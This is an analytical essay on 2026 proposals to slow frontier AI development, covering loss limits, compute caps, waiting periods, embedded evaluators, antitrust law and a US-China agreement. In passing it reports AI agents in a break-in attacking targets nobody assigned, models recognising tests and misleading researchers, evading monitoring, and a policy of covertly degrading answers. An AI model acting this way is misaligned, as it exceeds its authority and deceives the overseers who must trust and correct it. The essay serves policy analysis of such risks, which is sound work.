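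Resigning is more persuasive evidence of fear. If 5 per cent of frightened researchers resign in protest and 1 per cent of the others do, the same calculation gives an 83 per cent chance that a researcher who resigns is frightened. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and told the BBC that at the current rate of progress there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". TechRadar quoted the warning in *Pacing the Frontier*, a news feature with the same title as the employees' statement. Coxon very probably believes the warning, but it could still be wrong.

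### What the employees asked for

Employees of rival AI companies published that statement on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. Some of the signers are senior leaders, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

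The signers ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is weaker than the claim people often cite it for, that no company can safely slow down alone. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI goes further than the statement and says that nobody is willing to stop alone. But OpenAI did pause its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in, as Altman told reporters, so one company can evidently stop for a while. The request for government help depends on the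 further premise that competition would soon end any restraint by a single company.

Nobody has reported how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign, so the number of signatures can't show what share of the workforce agrees. Many frontier employees own shares in their companies and would lose money in a real slowdown. Asking a government to prepare for one costs them nothing yet, so their signatures are better evidence of worry than of willingness to accept limits. The statement leaves open who would control the tools. Sutskever says they must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

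### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, he writes, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI helps build the next generation. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, many OpenAI agents worked together to attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

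The first reason has some outside support from METR, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The botnet forecast is Amodei's own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Pachocki has a similar fear about control. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

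Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, because developers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

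His argument depends on findings from today's models still holding for much stronger ones. The recombinant DNA case partly supports this, since the useful safety evidence came from experiments with the real organisms. But models that recognise tests may mislead the researchers who study them, and a stronger model could do so in new ways.

He is less convincing about 2023. Developers could have used a pause then to agree on outside audits, and governments could have trained inspectors. Neither task requires a model that can deceive anyone. Three years later, he signed a statement saying the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development. He also now wants the public to have more time to decide how AI should be used, which was a reason to pause in 2023 too.

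A year or two is also a lot to gain from a moderate slowdown. If a dangerous level of capability is T months away at full speed, and every developer moves at a fraction s of full speed, they gain

T(1/s − 1)

months. For a level 12 months away, half speed gains one year and a third of full speed gains two. For a level six months away, it takes a third of full speed to gain one year and a fifth to gain two. If the current pace is double the ordinary one, a fifth of it is only 40 per cent of the ordinary pace, and this is hard to square with Amodei's promise that progress "will still seem fast". The levels he calls critical may lie further off than the botnet, in which case a gentler slowdown would do.

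Amodei has a large commercial stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to go public, and would benefit from everything he proposes. Amodei himself presents it as an advantage that companies could slow down together without losing commercial ground, which gives anyone worried about concentrated power a reason for suspicion.

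### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he agrees that frontier AI development needs to be paced, says that OpenAI has been discussing this for weeks, and promises to host embedded evaluators. *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026) takes its headline from Musk's reply. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) describes Altman, Musk and Amodei as publicly calling for a global slowdown.

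Neither Altman nor Musk committed to a speed or a date in his reply. Altman's promise about evaluators matters more than his agreement because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it. Musk had already supported a slowdown by signing the 2023 letter, and he founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Both men also compete with Anthropic. A shared slowdown keeps the capability gap between companies from growing, so those that expect to fall further behind have a commercial reason to support one, whatever they think of the danger.

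### Critics who see a bid for market power

NPR reported in September on critics who expect a freeze to make the big firms bigger. Much of this criticism concerns competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. AI companies that want to slow down together would therefore like an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

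Companies could profit from an agreement to slow AI development even if AI were harmless. Suppose two rivals each spend 10 billion dollars a year on new models only to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve that, each saves 5 billion a year and neither loses customers to the other, but customers wait longer for better products. The two companies would save less if a third stayed outside the agreement and kept improving its models, so the agreement is most profitable when it includes every serious competitor.

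A profitable agreement can still reduce a real danger, so the critics' case holds only if companies could make AI safe enough without it. Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so he is likely to look hard for a commercial motive.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, tells the laboratories to slow down voluntarily and ask for nothing in return, and would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models. Sacks sees Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, regards product safety as a company's basic duty, and rejects the idea that only government can ensure it, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* ("The AI giants' call to slow down is bargaining with the US government").

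Liability works if a developer expects to pay for the harm it does. The European Union's strict product liability rules, under which injured people don't have to prove fault, start on 9 December 2026. But a company that could pay at most 100 billion dollars would cover only a fifth of the damage from a 500-billion-dollar disaster, so it has less reason to prevent one. Victims may also be unable to prove whose model caused the harm. Liability is therefore better suited to ordinary accidents than to the botnet that Amodei fears.

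If the two leading companies followed Sacks' advice to slow down and nobody else did, their duopoly would weaken and the companies that ignored the advice would gain ground. Investors in smaller AI companies could profit from that, and they also tend to gain when governments don't require approval for new models.

### People who fear concentration more than loss of control

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects to the usual response of letting a few private companies decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities that did much of the early research can hardly access the best systems.

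Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy of secretly worsening a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the policy itself than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to adopt it.

Konwinski's argument depends on openness preventing more harm than it enables. Konwinski compares AI to medicine and aviation, where outsiders have exposed many mistakes. But publishing a mistake in those fields seldom lets thousands of strangers repeat it, while anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons where scientists could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory, and admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. Even if it never caught up with those companies, it would give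 outsiders the expertise to judge them. Konwinski is promoting the project, and so benefits if people believe that private laboratories have too much power.

Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, describes "overwhelming concern about the concentration of power" at Open Frontier, a meeting of researchers, academics and chief executives in San Francisco at the end of June. People who attend a meeting about keeping the frontier open are likely to think it is closing, so their concern is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

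Derek Levine, who has written a book about China's path to dominance, argues in Asia Times that fear of an imminent loss of control over AI is misplaced. He thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and states will control information while personalised AI gives each person a different version of reality. He would promote competition and transparency instead of slowing AI down.

This ranking depends heavily on the premise that AI finds patterns but lacks the lived experience behind major conceptual breakthroughs. Events have undercut that premise. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, already credited AI with breakthroughs in frontier mathematics, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems. Loss of control also may not require human-like creativity, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only persistence and hacking skill.

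Levine's proposed remedy, competition, also addresses only half of the diagnosed problem. It would keep one company from controlling what everybody reads, but ten competing assistants could give people more versions of reality than two would. A government could also encourage competition while slowing frontier AI development, so even someone who accepts Levine's ranking need not oppose a slowdown.

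### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, and said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. His argument assumes that China would not slow down too. If so, he has a point, because a leader only a few months ahead could soon lose its lead by slowing down alone. The argument applies to a slowdown that binds both countries only if nobody could enforce it. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that individual companies or countries would struggle to maintain restrictions until both governments and the main laboratories were negotiating together.

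Trump also has an economic reason to favour speed. Axios estimated in July that expectations about AI support about 40 per cent of the US stock market. Yet Nolan reported that the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Such delays give officials a say over who gets the best models, so a government can concentrate access to AI even while it opposes slower development.

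Chinese officials dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one.

Amodei's essay gives them grounds for suspicion. He writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wants pacing to preserve the American lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that the main task for America and its allies is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found "Cold War logic" in an earlier essay of his, which recommended an alliance of democracies protected by export controls.

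The complaint that pacing would protect an American lead is also fair, because if both countries slowed equally, China would take longer to reach America's present level. A Chinese government that thinks it can catch up would lose by accepting such a deal, unless it got something in return, such as access to chips or safety research. But a government that simply wanted to race without restrictions would make the same complaint, so we can't tell from the complaint alone what deal China might accept.

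### People who want AI sooner

Some people want faster AI development because they expect great benefits from it, and Amodei makes their case well. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument that slowing down would delay such cures assumes that medical progress depends on better models. Where progress depends more on clinical trials, or on doctors adopting existing models, slowing frontier development would delay cures less.

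The harm a slowdown could prevent also depends on how soon the danger comes. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI overtakes the best human experts within two years, and that it otherwise takes more than a decade. Slowing down today would then probably delay the benefits for years before preventing much harm. A one-in-five chance is still high enough to justify having the tools ready, which is all the employees asked for.

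The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, favours a slower pace because he wants AI to advance. He adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." His version holds if haste causes enough interruptions. Suppose a racing developer loses a share f of its time to accidents, repairs and government bans. A steadier developer that avoids them gets further in the long run if it moves at more than 1 − f times the racer's speed.

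So far the interruptions have been too short to justify much slowing on these grounds. If a racing developer lost four weeks of work a year, a steadier one that lost none could go only about 8 per cent slower without falling behind. A rare disaster could justify slowing more. A one-in-four chance of an accident that stops work for eight of the next ten years is an expected loss of two years, enough to justify going 20 per cent slower if that removes the danger. Rao, who unlike most of the others in this debate has no frontier model to sell, is therefore making an argument that depends on how likely a long shutdown is, and on whether a steady developer can avoid one that a reckless rival causes.

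### What surveys have asked

Surveys reach people who have less at stake, although the organisations that pay for them often have a position. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked Americans about safety rules and speed in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, ran a poll in autumn 2025. Pew Research Center asked about trust in companies in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers the clearest question about pace in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), though they asked it in 2023.

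| Survey | Sample and fieldwork | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules; 9% go as fast as possible |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How should the development of superhuman AI proceed? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% fast and without regulation, as now |
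| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024; 1,013 US-based AI experts, August–October 2024 | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | Little or none: 59% of the public, 55% of experts |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | What pace of AI progress over five years would make you most optimistic for humanity, if any change affected all projects equally? | 35% slower; 27% the current pace; 38% faster |

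Of the two results, Gallup's is the stronger evidence of public support for going slower. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants America to compete harder with China in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer. But the question pairs slower development with safety and data security, which few people oppose, and the only drawback it mentions is the slower pace. Support might fall if the question also mentioned China or delays to new medicines.

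AI researchers were far more evenly divided in 2023, with slightly more wanting faster progress than slower. They may know more about the benefits, and their careers depend on the field. All these surveys predate the acceleration and the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

None of the four surveys makes people choose between the risks of late safety testing and concentrated power. Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that every project would change speed equally, which ruled out a careful developer falling behind a careless one. In a separate question, 73 per cent of their respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Pew found that 62 per cent of the public had little or no confidence that government would regulate AI effectively. That is a problem for a slowdown that gives regulators more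 power, but Pew did not ask whether people would accept such a slowdown in exchange for safer systems.

If the Gallup and Pew percentages applied to the same people, at least 39 per cent of American adults would both distrust AI companies and want safety rules even if they slow AI development, because 80 and 59 add up to 39 more than 100. A pollster could ask those people whether they would prefer ten companies developing AI at today's speed or three developing it half as fast under strict safety rules.

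## How different slowdown designs change the two risks

Three developers at half speed may or may not be safer than ten at full speed, depending on the rule that slows them. Proposals differ in what they slow, whom they bind and who checks compliance. Small changes to any of these can determine whether the leading developer keeps the same lead, loses it to a rival or extends it out of public view.

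### The same year under four rules

Suppose a leader starts the year with a capability gap of three months. Without any rule, the leader progresses at twice the ordinary pace and its follower at 1.5 times. The gap changes each month by the difference between the two speeds, so a year of racing adds 12 × 0.5 = 6 months of ordinary progress. Suppose also that developers release models immediately unless a rule delays them. The table gives speeds as multiples of the ordinary pace and everything else in months of ordinary progress.

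| Rule | Speed of leader and follower | Gap after 12 months | Leader's progress during a four-month evaluation | Public's newest model is behind the best by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (race) | 2 and 1.5 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Both capped at the ordinary pace | 1 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the leader capped | 1 and 1.5 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| Race plus a six-month release delay | 2 and 1.5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

The common cap does best on both risks. If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up after six months and is three months ahead by the end of the year. Evaluators then have more time with the former leader's models, but the new leader makes six months of progress during a four-month evaluation and has no duty to wait for the result. How bad this is depends on how careful the follower is. If it is as careful as the old leader, little changes except that a different company has a lead of the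 same size.

The release delay does not change the race between developers. It gives evaluators six months to test a finished model, if the company gives them access, but in that time the company makes as much progress as would normally take a year. The public ends up further behind the leader than the follower is.

These results depend on two simplifications. The first is that the follower keeps its speed when the leader delays releases. If the follower had been copying released models and slowed to 1.2 times the ordinary pace, the gap would grow to 12.6 months. The second is that the capped companies don't save up better methods for later. If they kept discovering methods at racing speed but used only what the cap allows, after a year the leader would have 12 months of unused progress and the follower six. If the cap then ended and both used all of it, the gap would grow from three months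 to nine, the same as if they had raced all along.

### Vetting before release

The mildest proposals apply only once a model is finished. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that AI moves far faster than Congress, which can take several years to pass a law. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of the essay, describes a scheme modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block an unsafe release. In the same essay, Amodei asks regulators to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), so he doesn't want safety rules for models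 to delay cures.

The power to block is the main advance on voluntary testing, because a company can't ignore a bad result. But a compute threshold may miss the models that matter. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three very powerful internal models") that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. A threshold at 10²⁶, the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier models, would probably have missed many of them. Lawmakers could let an agency adjust the threshold and the tests as models change, but that gives officials more discretion over which companies may sell which models.

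Vetting at release also does not restrict internal deployment. In the example above, if officials took two months to vet each model, the leader's staff would legally have models four months of ordinary progress ahead of the public's.

By November, Amodei wanted the checks to start earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing. According to the newsletter *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Companies would also have to stop at set capability levels until their safety and security had caught up.

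Requiring safety tests during training would cover the period when untested models do the most research. Limiting the requirement to companies near the frontier would spare small newcomers the cost until they become serious competitors. But whoever can stop a company's training can also decide which companies keep competing, so the tester's independence matters much more than it would for a check at release.

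### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would limit the models themselves. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the key passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity (pretraining loss) falls to about 0.68–0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he expects models to recognise tests more often and today's auditing methods to become less effective. Developers would therefore commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would pass the first limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

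A limit tied to a milestone has an advantage over a pause of fixed length because it ends when the missing safety tool exists rather than on an arbitrary date. But developers would have to set the limit up well in advance. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain fitted, 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. At the earlier rate, the same drop would have taken almost 11 months.

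Companies would also need to measure loss in the same way. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model uses 1.2 tokens per word with a loss of 0.90 per token, and another uses 1.6 with a loss of 0.675. Both have a loss of 1.08 per word, but only the second seems to have passed a limit of 0.68. Measuring loss per character would solve this. The choice of text matters too, because OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which its rivals can't see. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build a shared dataset fairly easily. They also point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company has crossed the limit.

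Kaplan replied with three objections, one of which is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
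| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 represent about 17 months of progress at the index's earlier trend of 15.7 points a year, and a loss limit would have slowed none of it. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

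Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports this in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a speed limit for AI; Anthropic responds"). Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that immediately. A subtler trick would be to reduce the probability of every correct token to 80 per cent of what the model could have given it. With natural logarithms, this adds −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, to the loss, which would make a model with a true loss of 0.68 look like GPT-4o.

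Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect this to expose crude cheating but warn that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would also change what its loss means.

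Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to cause unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. It is unclear how much riskier this route is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make misaligned traits more common, so researchers may eventually find out.

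The objections are good reasons not to rely on loss alone. Kaplan would share loss data but add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Although Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, they still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their reason is that companies could improve an imperfect standard once they had one.

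Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that companies discover but can't yet use. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays the same concern from Anthropic, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Someone could leak or steal those methods, or a company could break the standard and return quickly to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues think this makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, which may never happen if developers lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to also restrict research on better pretraining methods.

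A fixed ceiling affects power differently from a cap on speed. The first developer to reach the ceiling must wait while others catch up, so the gap in pretraining closes. If a follower starts three months behind and moves at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, it catches up in two months. The leader can still stay ahead through reinforcement learning, and a developer outside the agreement can overtake everyone in it.

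### Caps on compute for AI research

A cap on the compute that companies use to improve AI would slow both the discovery of better methods and the training of models built with them, so it would leave fewer unused discoveries than a loss limit would. Westover and Sheffield's version would let a company use the rest of its compute for safety research and for serving outside customers.

The effect of a compute cap depends on whether it includes the compute that runs AI researchers. On Cotra's assumption that research output grows with the square root of labour and of experiment compute, halving experiment compute alone reduces output to 71 per cent. If AI agents do nearly all the work and the cap also halves their number, output falls to 50 per cent. If the cap covers only experiment compute, a company could make up the whole loss by running twice as many agents.

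Larsen and colleagues point out that companies could later move the compute back into research and cause a burst of progress. Because the chips are already installed and running, the switch could take just an afternoon, so quarterly inspections would be of little use.

Companies could also misreport capability research as safety work. Suppose a company may use 30 of its 100 units of compute for capability research, uses all 30, and reports another 40 as safety work. If a quarter of that safety work is really capability research, the company is a third over its limit. An expert would have to review individual projects to find this out, and even honest researchers may disagree about how to classify a project that makes a model both safer and more useful.

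### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

The speed limit in Amodei's November essay targets recursive self-improvement more directly. For a set time after training a significantly more capable model, a company would not use it to improve future models, though safety and security staff could use it immediately. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted only 14, and attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

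Fourteen days is just long enough for a typical METR evaluation but far too short for reviews like those METR published in the autumn, which came out more than three months after the date they covered. Even the longest wait Amodei recommends would have been slightly too short for those reviews.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, both well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped for. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, and the delays would be longer if each new system were a bigger improvement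 on the one before.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similarly low figure without a detailed model. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe choice is to stop. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

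The rule also needs to define what counts as a new model. A company that trains continuously could make many small improvements, none of which counts as an advance by itself. If the wait applied to every small improvement instead, researchers might rarely get to use current models. The rule could avoid this problem by limiting how far the model used for research may be ahead of the last one that evaluators examined.

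A waiting period can spread power if the company sells its model in the meantime, because customers then get the model before the company's researchers can use it to build the next one. But Parekh notes that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Both pauses are defensible as safety measures, but together they give the company exclusive use of its best model for research once the 14-day waiting period ends.

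Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment first. Amodei calls this a substantial delay, since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader in the 12-month example stopped all progress for six weeks, its gap would shrink from three months to about 0.9 months. Anthropic is giving up less than that because it can still do reinforcement learning and other research. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't expect the delay to ruin the company.

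### Who checks, and who pays them

Outsiders can't observe a waiting period or a limit on research compute, so somebody inside the company has to check. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and he says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has announced a pilot with OpenAI meant to lead to embedded evaluations.

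Karpf expects companies to capture such evaluators. Bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas a voluntary evaluator can work at a company only as long as the company allows it. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, data and office who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. But if Anthropic's funders pay evaluators the going rate, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen auditing Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. The critic SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, adds that METR has too few staff and only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

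METR's record supports part of this criticism. METR faulted Anthropic's risk report even though Anthropic had given it access, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from fully explaining its conclusions about research speed to readers. The evaluators' lack of legal authority therefore seems a bigger weakness than their pay.

A law could address both risks. It could guarantee evaluators access to a company's models and the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission. A levy could fund evaluators' salaries, so that no company controls the pay of those who examine it. Fifty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The law could also make evaluators wait before joining a company they have examined, though this would put off some good candidates.

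Embedded evaluators don't automatically reduce concentrated power. If they report only in confidence, only a few dozen more people know about the best models. If one organisation supplies all the evaluators, its failure means that every company's check fails. Using several organisations reduces this danger, but more people know each company's secrets.

### Competition law and agreements between companies

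Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each laboratory could adopt individually. This matters in American antitrust law, because a company may normally decide by itself to produce less, even where it would be illegal for rivals to agree to do so. If Anthropic announces a 14-day wait and OpenAI later copies it, a court may find no agreement between them. A joint commitment not to train beyond a common limit looks much more like an agreement, even if its purpose is safety.

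Separate promises avoid this problem but do little to end a race, because each company can withdraw its promise. Anthropic describes its own steps as experiments, and a rival that expects them to end after a few months has little reason to give anything up in return.

If Congress set the limits, companies could follow them without agreeing among themselves, and each could rely on the others being bound by the same law. Passing that law might take years. Congress could act faster by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, but then the leading companies would write the rules. An exemption would be less dangerous if it covered only published safety limits, expired after a year or two and excluded any deal on prices or customers. Congress could also let smaller developers and consumer groups challenge a limit that protects the leaders without making anybody safer.

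Companies could legally share some information, such as by publishing safety test results, without agreeing to slow down. Each could then decide alone whether to wait. This works only if a company responds to a rival's worrying result with caution. If it tries to get ahead while the rival fixes the problem, publishing the results makes the race worse.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

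A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress hasn't passed it.

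A legally required pause is the strongest design for dealing with late testing, if everyone obeys it. The leader makes no progress during an evaluation, so evaluators can take as long as they need. The pause also ends the race between American companies, and because the law requires it, it avoids the antitrust problem of companies agreeing among themselves to slow down.

But an American law can't stop developers in China. If the leader in the 12-month example stops and a foreign follower continues at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, the follower overtakes it after two months and is 15 months ahead by the end of the year. This overstates the danger if the follower relied on copying American models or training on American chips. Even then, the follower would lose its main competitor, and evaluators in the United States would have no access to the systems that mattered most.

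If the definition of a precursor covers systems that people already use, as the title in Reason suggests, the new department might have to decide which of them can stay in use. That would give it great influence over existing companies as well as future technology.

In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. It could leave most AI products alone and would resemble Amodei's speed limit without an end date. Legislators would have to decide how much AI help turns ordinary research into self-improvement. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but companies already use AI for much of the work. A ban that applied only once no human was involved would come too late to affect most of the acceleration.

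### An agreement between the United States and China

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which limits how long American companies could slow down alone. A bilateral agreement would remove that limit if neither side could cheat for long.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to move at the ordinary pace. If China secretly moves at twice that pace, it catches up in six months. At 1.5 times the pace, it takes a year. Inspectors must find the violation sooner than that for the United States to respond while it is still ahead. If the United States cheats by doubling its pace, its lead grows from six months to 12 in half a year, so China needs quick detection just as much. Several arms agreements of the last century failed to detect violations in time or never got far enough for detection to matter.

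Limits on compute are easier to verify than loss limits or waiting periods. Inspectors can find large data centres and count chips, but to check a loss limit they would need each country's most secret training data, and to check a waiting period they would have to watch researchers at work. Limits on compute become less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a project that fills eight data centres today will fit into one in three years. The surprisingly small training runs that McCandlish disclosed suggest that developers might already be able to hide important work.

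The two governments have so far agreed on much less than this. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that "joint guardrails" were needed, but Trump gave no details. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could help later, because inspectors who find something suspicious will need a quick way to ask whether it was an accident.

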